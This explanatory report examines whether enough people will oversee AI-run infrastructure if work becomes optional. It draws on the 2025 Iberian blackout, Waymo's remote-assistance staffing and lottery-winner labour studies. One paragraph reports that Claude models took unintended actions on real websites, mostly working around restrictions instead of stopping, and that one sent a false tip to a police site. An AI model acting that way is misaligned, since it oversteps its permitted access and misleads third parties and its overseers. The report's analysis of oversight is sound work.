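# Will enough people be willing and able to oversee AI-run infrastructure if work becomes optional?

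## What overseeing AI-run infrastructure means, and what optional work means

An overseer is a person whose task is to watch an automated system, such as an AI, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it before the harm spreads. Power grids, water works, transport networks and the software they rely on already depend on automatic control, and their operators are now adding AI.

Overseers are paid for their work today. Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to produce so much wealth that most people will not need a wage. Work would then be optional, meaning that people could live acceptably without a wage, whether or not jobs exist. Control rooms would still need people willing to work the night shift and able to catch a rare failure, and it is not obvious that there would be enough of them.

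### A shift in a control room

The grid operators on duty in Spain on 28 April 2025 are a useful example of oversight because investigators later reconstructed their shift almost second by second. They worked with ordinary rule-following automation, not AI, but the overseer's job was the same. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes that job as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then returns to monitoring, since every intervention changes the system.

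Around midday the grid began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth between regions. According to the trade publication Modern Power Systems, one oscillation was mainly local to Spain and Portugal. Another, from 12:19 to 12:22, was part of a swing across the whole continental grid that repeated about every five seconds. The operators cut exports to France, coupled power lines in the south of Spain and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between Spain and France.

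The oscillations died down, but the measures that calmed them also left the transmission lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the European association of grid operators, explains that Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, which lower it and which staff switch on and off by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them while voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there wasn't enough time to connect the rest.

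Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years began at 12:32:57, when the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and tripped more generators. Within 24 seconds of the first trip, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, isolating the peninsula's grid. Automatic defences cut off customers to save the system, but reducing demand does not lower an excessive voltage.

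ENTSO-E's panel found many interacting causes, including generators that did not help to control voltage, and it assigned no blame. The case therefore does not show that better operators would have prevented the blackout. Nobody could have diagnosed anything in those 24 seconds. The useful human decisions had to come in the minutes before, when voltage was still within limits and an operator had to foresee how fixing one problem would affect another.

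Gaube and colleagues list what such a decision requires. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time left. On 28 April the reactors were in place and the staff were allowed to use them, but manual switching was too slow.

### Why people still watch AI systems

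By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they have a smaller role in physical infrastructure. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their allies, describes the usual division. Close to the machinery, predictive models flag anomalies, forecast maintenance and offer recommendations to operators. Language models are mostly used in the business offices. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce a plausible falsehood and an operator may act on it. That advice dates from December 2025 and the models have improved a good deal since, so it may change. The agencies also worry that a model becomes less accurate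 as the plant around it changes, and that its decisions are hard to explain. Greater capability alone is less likely to resolve these two problems.

More capable systems also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune covered that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went into the spam folder, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but detecting and reporting it took two months. Unlike the Spanish operators,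 who had only seconds to act, people had plenty of time to catch this error but didn't notice it at first.

Another reason is that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to deal with the risks that technical safeguards leave. Gaube and colleagues, who cite the article, warn that a badly designed post can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to prevent it. Such posts create an illusion of control, and filling more of them would not improve safety.

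### Checking each decision, supervising many systems, standing by

How many overseers a system needs, and how good they have to be, depends heavily on how an employer arranges the work.

An overseer can check every decision. For example, a radiologist might read each AI-written scan report and correct it before it reaches the patient's doctor. This is expensive because the human hours grow with the number of decisions, but the radiologist stays in practice by reading scans all day.

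One person can instead supervise many systems at once, watching alarms and summaries and opening individual cases only when something seems off. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower version in which staff review days or weeks of pooled data, as when a hospital safety officer checks whether a diagnostic model is getting worse. Supervising this way saves a great deal of labour, but the supervisor sees only what the instruments report, so an error that sets off no alarm can go on for a long time.

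A person on standby takes over only when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which Gaube and colleagues call handover. Someone in this role has little to do for most of a career, and then a few minutes of extremely demanding work. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, and unused skills tend to fade.

Real jobs combine these roles. The Spanish operators supervised a whole country's generators and also stood by to respond to oscillations. The distinction still matters for staffing, because an employer who moves staff from checking each decision to standing by needs fewer people, but each has a harder job.

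### Will work become optional?

The best-known forecast comes from Elon Musk. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, reports that Musk compared optional work to growing vegetables in the backyard, which is harder than going to the shop but which some people do because they like it. Musk expects millions of robots to make goods and services so plentiful that everyone could receive a "universal high income", but he gave no details of how it would function. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that Musk repeated the forecast at the White House in September 2026. When a reporter objected that people without a job would not get the promised healthcare, Musk replied that jobs have always changed, which is closer to what the sceptics say.

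Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the argument more carefully in *Life after work*. They argue that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but would also multiply output, because an AI workforce can grow far faster than a human one. People would then live on investments, pensions and state payments. They expect the payments to be generous because countries have spent a rising share of national income on social programmes for a century. They calculate that a tenfold rise in US output, with tax revenue rising in proportion, could pay for a retirement age of 18 and more than $150,000 a year per adult. All three write for Mechanize, whose stated goal is to bring this future about as soon as possible, so they are not neutral.

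Others in the industry speak more conditionally. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. According to Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI now thinks fixed cash payments alone will not be enough and wants citizens to own a share of what AI produces.

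The opposing view is that human work will persist because new technology keeps creating new kinds of it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson) points out that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Few farmers in 1900 could have imagined software engineers, and people today may be just as bad at imagining the jobs AI will create. The paper includes guiding AI systems and interpreting their outputs among the possible new jobs, so by its account oversight could help keep people employed. Official forecasts in Germany are consistent with this view. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that the head of the country's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and that a similar number may emerge.

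The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050, and they see a serious possibility that human labour will lose its scarcity value. They also recall that human-machine teams briefly beat both humans and machines playing alone at chess, until the machines improved and the human stopped adding anything. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that labour is heading towards full automation, but doubted Musk's dates because robots are still expensive and specialised.

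Barnett and colleagues disagree with Autor and Thompson mainly over who would get the money. Work can be optional only if the wealth exists and reaches people who do not work. Barnett and colleagues rely on the historical trend in social spending to argue that it would reach them. Autor and Thompson doubt that the owners of the machines would be so generous, and fear for democracy in a country where most citizens are seen as claimants. The historical trend is real, but it developed in societies where most adults worked and paid tax, and it is a big assumption that it would continue in one where they do not.

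If Musk is right and people come to have enough to live on without a job, overseer jobs could well remain, because the law may require a human even where a machine would be cheaper. But the people who might fill those jobs would be free to turn them down.

### Willingness, ability and numbers

The question can be split into three parts. Willingness is whether people who could live without the wage would still take the job, train for it and turn up. Ability is whether they could catch a failure and handle it, including with the automated help switched off. The third part is how many such people the systems need.

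Someone may be keen to oversee infrastructure but not competent to do it, and an expert may be bored enough to leave. Gaube and colleagues also list skill and willingness as separate requirements, but by willingness they mean something narrower: whether a person already at the desk feels responsible enough, and tolerates enough risk, to intervene. A person who gladly volunteers for the post might still hesitate to shut down a city's water supply. Willingness and ability also affect each other over time, because nobody becomes a competent grid operator without first being willing to spend years learning.

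### How economists measure the effect of unearned income

Unearned income is money a person receives without working for it, such as a prize, an inheritance, a dividend or a state payment. Most of the evidence on willingness comes from studies of what people do when they receive it.

Standard theory predicts that people work less when they no longer need the income. In the model in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), a person works first out of need and then out of choice, and takes more leisure as income from other sources rises, until at some point it is best to stop altogether. If work also provides structure, purpose or meaning, people who value those enough may keep working even at a market wage of zero. Korinek and Juelfs also conclude that a society phasing out work should begin with people whose productivity and job satisfaction are low.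 By that logic, a skilled operator who likes the job should be among the last to stop, though this describes what would be best for society as a whole and does not predict what operators will do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator earns $40 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, for $72,000. The operator starts to receive $20,000 a year from a trust and cuts back to 1,550 hours. The wage has not changed, so the whole reduction of 250 hours is an *income effect*: the change in how much people work because they are richer. Earnings have fallen by $10,000, to $62,000. Dividing that change by the extra unearned income gives the *marginal propensity to earn*:

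−$10,000 / $20,000 = −0.5

In words, each extra dollar of unearned income lowers earnings by 50 cents. The operator is still better off, with $82,000 in all.

If the $20,000 comes from the state, which pays for it with a 25% tax on wages, an hour of work brings in $30 instead of $40. The operator now gives up less by taking an hour off, and drops another 100 hours. A change in hours caused by a change in hourly pay is a *substitution effect*. The pure substitution effect here is somewhat larger than 100 hours, because the tax also makes the operator a little poorer, which pushes hours back up. A trust fund produces only an income effect, while a benefit that shrinks as earnings rise produces both effects.

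If each worker cuts their hours slightly, employers need more workers. A desk staffed day and night needs 8,760 hours a year, which is about 4.9 people at 1,800 hours each and about 5.7 at 1,550. Employers can cover that gap by hiring, but it is harder to cope when experienced people leave altogether or nobody starts the training. Either problem may not show up in an average marginal propensity to earn.

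The effect of unearned income on work is hard to measure because people who have such income differ in other ways from people who don't. Someone with large dividends may have worked hard to buy the shares, and a simple comparison would then make dividends look like a cause of hard work. A *quasi-experiment* avoids this problem by comparing groups that were separated by chance or an existing rule instead of by a researcher. In a lottery, for example, luck alone decides who wins among people who bought the same tickets, so a later gap in average earnings between winners and losers is probably due to the prize.

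Such a study measures how a few people respond while everyone around them still needs a job. When one operator wins a prize and leaves, the employer can recruit someone who depends on wages. If everyone has the income, possible replacements have it too, and their *reservation wage*, the lowest pay at which they will accept that particular job, has probably risen as well. The employer must then pay more, make the work more attractive or leave the job unfilled.

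## Driverless taxis and control rooms: how many overseers are needed

An employer can probably afford to pay a few hundred overseers whatever they ask, but probably not a few million. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a good first case because its cars already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026 it completed about 1.53 million rides in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

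### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained that a car's driving system sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. Software passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The driving system can then use or reject the answer, and the agent is free to take another request. This usually takes seconds, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives.

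Agents cannot steer the cars. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. Its only tool for moving a car can prompt a stopped vehicle to drive off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, the team had used it only in training.

This resembles one person supervising many systems, except that the car alerts an agent only when it detects a problem, so its undetected mistakes go unreported. Agents also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The car didn't reject the information, although Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions.

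### About 43 cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half the agents work in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. These appear to be the latest staffing figures Waymo has published. The fleet has grown since, so the ratio may have changed.

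At 4.9 people per round-the-clock seat, Waymo must employ about 340 agents to keep 70 on duty. That is one employed agent for every nine cars. It also needs mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, though most of them are not overseers.

Even so, seventy agents on duty around the clock supply only 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. If the agents were busy every minute, the average ride would get less than two minutes of human attention. The true figure is presumably lower, but outsiders can't calculate it because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

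Other operators have used far more people. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, reports that Cruise, a former rival, had 1.5 workers per car, although that count may include people who were not on shift. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. Under a one-to-three rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February instead of 70. The law can therefore affect the number of overseers more than the quality of the driving does.

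### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from an agent and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution early on and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

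Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. Some lights were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), writes in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is almost certainly the number of stops, since there were not that many robotaxis in the area.

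The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, who had to wait to report the problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the cars' ability to drive, although software generated all those requests. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if each agent sees only one car's request.

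It is unclear how many more agents would have been enough. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles, although the company had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

### Average load and peak load

A small example with invented numbers shows why a staff that is large enough on a normal day can fall behind so quickly.

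Suppose a company runs 1,200 cars. Each car sends one request an hour on average, and each request takes an agent one minute. That makes 20 requests a minute, enough to keep 20 agents busy. Requests arrive unevenly, so the company puts 30 agents on duty.

If the power fails, 300 cars might reach dark traffic lights within five minutes and each send one extra request. With the ordinary 100, the agents would then receive 400 requests in that time. They can answer 150, leaving 250 cars waiting. After that, ordinary requests still occupy 20 of the 30 agents, so the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another 25 minutes to clear. In practice it would take longer, because cars that get through one dark junction soon reach the next, and stationary cars obstruct the others.

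| Agents on duty | Cars waiting after five minutes | Further minutes to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 250 | 25 |
| 40 | 200 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Handling the average load takes 20 agents, but avoiding a queue during the power cut takes 80. A company that staffs for the average will look efficient on almost every day of the year, but its customers will have to queue in a power cut like this one.

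A larger fleet needs fewer agents per car to cover ordinary fluctuations in requests. If cars send requests independently, the number of agents busy at any moment varies by roughly the square root of its average, which is about 4.5 for an average of 20 and about 14 for an average of 200. If a company needs 30 agents, one ten times larger could therefore manage with about 230 instead of 300. But in a power cut, many cars need help for the same reason, so ten times as many cars in the affected area would send ten times as many extra requests.

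Waymo can move work between its four centres, so agents who would otherwise be serving Phoenix can help with a surge in San Francisco, as long as Phoenix is quiet. But a faulty software update could affect every city at once. A large blackout would also keep the overseers of water, transport and telephone networks busy, so their employers could not lend each other staff.

The alternative is to have the cars send fewer requests. Waymo told the regulator that it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. It also said that an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, if only one in ten of the 300 cars asked for confirmation, 30 agents could answer them all without a queue. This is much cheaper than paying 50 more people to wait for a power cut. But it also means fewer human checks when the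 streets are unusually chaotic, and it only helps with types of surge that somebody has anticipated. Guillaud reports that fireworks and traffic jams disrupted the robotaxis again on 4 July 2026, and that many ran out of battery.

A company can also make an unanswered request less harmful. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026). This is harder on a crowded city street, where a stopped car may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance, and a power grid has no equivalent way to stop safely.

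### How many people work in today's control rooms

The United States runs much of its infrastructure with few people overseeing it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that around 2023 the country had roughly 10,000 power-grid dispatchers, just under 6,000 nuclear reactor operators, 24,000 air traffic controllers and 125,000 water and wastewater plant operators. Together they number about 165,000, or 0.1% of the roughly 160 million Americans in work.

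This total is only a rough guide to the number of overseers. It includes many water operators who spend much of the day taking samples and adjusting pumps, and it leaves out railway dispatchers, refinery operators and the engineers who keep software running. But even ten times the total would be only about 1% of the workforce.

The harder problem is that overseers of different systems are not interchangeable. A reactor operator typically trains for 18 months to two years to get a licence and must keep practising to hold it. An air traffic controller spends a few months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, then usually two to three years qualifying at a particular facility. Grid dispatchers generally need a certificate and a year or more of on-the-job training. Water operators also learn mostly on the job, but they need a state licence, and the higher grades require years of experience.

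Air traffic control shows how a small shortage can persist. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration was about 3,000 controllers short of its target, although the typical controller earned well over $100,000 a year. That shortage is tiny relative to a workforce of 160 million, but recruits take years to qualify and some never do, so higher pay would not fill the posts quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency has warned that about a third of water utility operators could retire within ten years.

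If work became optional, a modest number of departures from such posts could therefore do a lot of damage, even if plenty of people elsewhere were willing to work. Waymo could replace its agents more easily, because they handle narrow questions and it can train new ones for one type of request at a time.

### Will the number fall or rise?

The average number of agents at work is the number of cars, times the requests each car sends per hour, times the hours an agent spends on each request. AI progress and wider deployment change these three factors in different directions.

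The number of overseers needed could fall because better systems need help less often. Waymo told Markey in a letter that requests per mile have dropped materially, and that it expects this to continue and its staffing to change accordingly. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) distinguish capability, meaning how good an AI's output is when it works, from reliability, meaning how often it works. In their model, greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback, but greater capability alone does not change how often people have to step in. By that reasoning, a car that drives more smoothly but gets stuck just as often needs as many agents as before.

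The number of overseers could rise because there will be many more systems. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. With five times as many cars, requests per car must fall by 80% to keep the number of agents level, if the time per request stays the same. That time may well go up, since the cars will probably stop needing help with the easy questions first. New places also bring new problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to 15 US cities.

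Expansion may also be slower than planned. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving after a California ban, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

Each system will probably have fewer overseers, at least where the law allows it. The total number could rise or fall, depending on how much more work AI does. If AI did a hundred times as much work and each unit of work needed a hundredth of the attention, as many people would be needed as now.

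Peak demand for agents is likely to fall more slowly than average demand. In the example of the 1,200 cars, halving ordinary requests reduces the average load from 20 agents to 10, but the number needed to avoid a queue during the power cut falls only from 80 to 70. As the AI improves, a larger share of the agents a company needs would be on standby.

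## Lottery winners and heirs: who stops working after a windfall

A lottery prize comes close to isolating the income effect, because winners are drawn by chance and their wages stay the same. But people who buy more tickets win more often and may differ from those who buy few, so comparing winners with the general population would confuse the effect of the money with those differences. Researchers avoid this mainly by comparing winners with each other.

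### Three ways to make the comparison fair

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, sorted Swedish lottery players into groups within which only chance determined the size of the prize. One source was a type of bank account that paid out prizes instead of interest, which about half of all Swedes held in the late 1980s. In the December 1990 draw, 1,509 account holders each won exactly one fixed prize, whose size did not depend on how much they had saved. Another source was a scratch-card game whose winners went on a morning television show and drew a second ticket from a stack to find out how much they had won. Within the groups, age, sex, education and earlier earnings did not predict the size of the prize, as expected if the sorting worked.

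American tax records don't show how many lottery tickets anyone bought, so *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) compares people who had already won with people who would win in a later year. It uses tax records for 1999 to 2016 and covers about 91,000 people of working age who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. In this method, called an event study, researchers line up everyone's earnings by the number of years before or after the win and look for a change in the year of the win. The two groups' earnings ran parallel for seven years before the first group won, and then diverged.

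Inheritances are far more common than large prizes but harder to study, since heirs often expect the money and tend to have richer parents. *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records from the Swiss canton of Bern, which contain 135,150 inheritances and 5,340 lottery wins above 10,000 francs. It compares people who received different amounts at the same age and in the same year. This assumes that the size of an inheritance is more or less random among such people, which is a stronger assumption than a lottery study needs. In its favour, heirs to large and small sums had similar earnings trends in the three years before the money arrived, and also matching people on earlier income and wealth barely changed the results.

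### How much less winners earn

American lottery winners' wages fell by an average of $3,572, or about 10%, in the first full year after the win and did not recover over the next four years. For each extra $100 of after-tax wealth, a household earned about $2.30 less in each of those five years. This drop was $1.30 for households in the lowest quarter of incomes and $3.10 for those in the highest.

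In Sweden, winning the lottery reduced yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize for more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) lowered them by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average.

A prize has to last a 30-year-old longer than a 60-year-old, so Golosov and colleagues also converted each one into a yearly income. They calculated how much the winner could spend every year if the money had to last until age 80 and earned 2.5% interest. The average win, $181,200 per adult after tax, comes to about $8,100 a year, or roughly $4.50 for every $100 won. Dividing the $2.30 fall in earnings by that $4.50 gives the marginal propensity to earn:

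−$2.30 / $4.50 ≈ −0.5

The published estimate is −0.52, meaning that an extra dollar of unearned income lowered earnings by about 50 cents, similar to the drop for the hypothetical grid operator with a trust fund. The calculation assumes that winners spread their money evenly over their lives. Golosov and colleagues checked this against the interest and dividends that winners later reported to the tax authorities and got almost the same answer, so most winners evidently saved most of the money.

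### Yearly and lifetime figures

Some studies instead report a lifetime propensity to earn, which is the change in a person's total earnings over the rest of their career, divided by the prize. Cesarini and colleagues use a model to estimate that it runs from −0.17 for people who win at 20 to −0.04 for those who win at 60. Much of the gap between these Swedish estimates and the American −0.52 comes from arithmetic rather than from Swedes responding less to money.

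Suppose two people each win $100,000, which earns no interest, and spend it in equal yearly amounts until they are 80. Both retire at 65 and have the same yearly propensity of −0.5.

| | Wins at 40 | Wins at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income per year | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Fall in earnings per year | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Working years left | 25 | 5 |
| Total earnings given up | $31,250 | $12,500 |
| Lifetime propensity | −0.31 | −0.13 |

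Lifetime propensities are smaller than yearly ones because people also spend the prize in retirement, when they have no earnings left to cut. Age can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In the table, the 60-year-old cuts earnings by twice as much each year but gives up less than half as much in total.

The Swiss figures show the same pattern. For every 1,000 francs inherited, people aged 60 to 64 earned 12 francs less per year and 38 francs less over what remained of their careers. For people aged 50 to 54 the figures were 9 and 119. (Brülhart and colleagues first scale every sum up to what it would be worth at age 90, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the Swedish or American ones either.)

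The yearly figure is more useful to an employer who has to fill next month's shifts, and the lifetime figure to someone deciding whether long, expensive training will pay off.

### Why American winners respond more than Europeans

Golosov and colleagues recalculated their results using other researchers' definitions. The best-known Swedish estimate of the yearly propensity is −0.14, but it covers only the winner's own earnings, after tax. Spouses also cut back, though by less, and because Swedish taxes are high, a worker who gives up 100 kronor of pay loses much less than that in take-home pay. When measured by household and before tax, as in the American study, the Swedish figure is −0.33. The difference in definitions therefore accounts for about half the gap between the Swedish −0.14 and the American −0.52.

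The same problem affects studies within one country. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed Massachusetts lottery winners and estimated the propensity at only −0.11, and many economists concluded that income effects were negligible. When Golosov and colleagues adopted that study's choices, such as counting prizes before tax and assuming a 10% interest rate, their estimate shrank from −0.52 to −0.13.

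The other half of the gap between Sweden and the United States seems to be real. For every $100 of wealth, households earned about $1.30 less per year in both Sweden and the Netherlands, compared with $2.30 less in the United States. Nobody has established the cause. Pension rules may contribute, since Cesarini and colleagues found no clear effect of prizes on retirement and note that the Swedish system encourages most people to retire at 65. Whatever the cause, an estimate from one country may be a poor guide for planners in another.

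### Most winners keep their jobs

In surveys, by contrast, most lottery winners seem to keep working. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from Google DeepMind, report that 85% to 89% of winners did so in several American and Swedish studies. In today's dollars, the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Even the American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. People were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or they already had a rewarding job, which suggests that they got something from it besides pay.

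The surveys and the tax records are compatible because the surveys measure how many winners still work, while the tax records measure how much they earn. If five out of 100 winners with equal earnings stop working and the other 95 earn 5% less than before, total earnings fall by almost 10%, but a survey would correctly show that 95% are still working.

American tax records show a fairly similar pattern. The share of winners with a job fell by 3.7 percentage points for each $100,000 of wealth, or nearly 7 points at the average win. About 79% of the winners had a job beforehand, so roughly one worker in twelve stopped. That is slightly fewer than in the surveys, as expected, since most of the surveyed winners had won more. About half of the total fall in winners' wages came from people leaving work, and the rest came from people who kept working but earned less.

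In Sweden, a prize of a million kronor lowered the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points and shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%. Winners also earned less from work, and about four-fifths of that drop came from shorter hours, counting people who stopped working as zero hours. Chan and colleagues report that many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time.

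Even if most operators kept working after a windfall, the departures would hurt a control room more than the shorter hours. If everyone on the rota worked 4% less, a desk staffed day and night would need about 5.1 people instead of 4.9. But if 11% to 15% of the roughly 6,000 reactor operators in the United States left, the same share as in the surveys, plants would lose 650 to 900 specialists they could not quickly replace. This is only a rough guide, because reactor operators may well behave differently from lottery winners in general.

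### The response peaks between 55 and 64

In the Swiss records, earnings fell much more after a windfall among older people than among younger ones. Among heirs aged 55 to 59, an inheritance twice as large was associated with a further drop in earnings of roughly 6%. For heirs in their early thirties, the further drop was below 1%, which Brülhart and colleagues cannot distinguish from zero. Lottery winners aged 60 to 64 reacted most strongly, with a further drop of about 21% for a doubled prize, though this estimate is based on fewer than 600 people.

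Older workers have fewer years over which to spread the money, so the same sum gives them more to spend each year. They can also leave work more easily, because Swiss workers can formally retire early from the age of 58. Early retirement explains almost the entire response to a windfall at ages 60 to 64, and the effect in that age group vanished when Brülhart and colleagues excluded early retirees. At ages 55 to 59, early retirement accounted for only about a fifth of the response.

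American winners near retirement behaved similarly. Among those aged 62 to 64, each extra $100,000 raised the chance of leaving the labour force by about 5 percentage points. This figure includes people who stayed out for at least five years, so most were not taking sabbaticals. In Sweden, by contrast, the yearly fall in earnings was quite similar across ages.

Averaged over all ages, Swiss earnings fell only about half as much after an inheritance as after a lottery win of similar size. Brülhart and colleagues think this is because heirs expect to inherit and have already been working or saving less for years. Their model, which includes these earlier adjustments, bounds the lifetime propensity to earn at −0.31 for inherited wealth, compared with an estimate of −0.15 for lottery prizes.

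Another possible explanation is that people who dream of quitting are more likely to play the lottery. To test this, the researchers compared heirs who also played with other heirs. The two groups mostly reacted alike, except at ages 60 to 64, where the players hardly reacted at all. The difference between inheritances and prizes is also statistically clear only for people aged 55 to 64. Anticipation is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

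A generous state income would probably follow years of public debate, so people could anticipate it, making it more like an inheritance than a lottery win. If people adjust their work plans to money they expect, some might turn down long training courses or plan an earlier retirement before the first payment arrived.

### A $1 million prize at two incomes

In the American results, well-paid people react more strongly when the response is measured in dollars, but an employer needs to know what share of someone's work disappears.

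The table compares two single people who each receive $1 million after tax, one from the lowest quarter of incomes and one from the highest. It applies the average rates for each person's group. Usual earnings are what single winners in each group would have earned without a prize.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly earnings per $100 won | $1.30 | $3.10 |
| Fall after a $1 million prize | $13,000 | $31,000 |
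| Usual yearly earnings | $14,700 | $58,300 |
| Fall as a share of earnings | 88% | 53% |

The order reverses. The high-income winner gives up more than twice as many dollars but a much smaller share of earnings.

Both estimated falls in earnings are probably too large, because the average rates come mostly from smaller prizes. For wins between $30,000 and $300,000, households earned over $5.50 less per year for each $100 won, but for wins above $1 million the figure was under $1. One reason is that earnings can't fall below zero, and the low-income winner in the table is already close to that limit.

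Even with much smaller sums, low-income winners cut back on work more than high-income winners. An extra $1,000 of unearned income per year lowered the earnings of single winners by 2.1% in the lowest income quarter and 1.2% in the highest. Among married winners, earnings fell by 3.9% and 1.1%. The low-income response was also larger among both men and women. Low-income winners were more than twice as likely to stop working. For each $100,000 won, the share with a job fell by 5.2 percentage points in the lowest quarter and 2.3 in the highest.

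The Swiss results differ slightly. Heirs above and below the median income reduced their earnings by about the same proportion. So the evidence from the two countries is mixed on whether poorer people reduce their earnings by a larger proportion, but there is no sign in either country that richer people do.

### Most prizes are too small to live on

Half of the American winners received less than about $44,000 per adult after tax, which is worth about $1,900 a year. A 44-year-old earning the winners' average wage of $34,500 would expect to make about $725,000 before turning 65, and fewer than one winner in twenty received that much. Most winners were more comfortable but still needed a job.

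Optional work could involve far larger sums than most lottery wins. Barnett and colleagues imagined $150,000 a year per adult, compared with about $8,100 from the average win. Multiplying $150,000 by the estimate of −0.52 would predict a $78,000 fall in earnings, which is more than most people earn. The estimate comes from modest incomes and cannot simply be scaled up. The surveys of multimillion-dollar winners are more relevant and fairly encouraging, although winners who had kept their jobs may have been more willing to answer questions about work.

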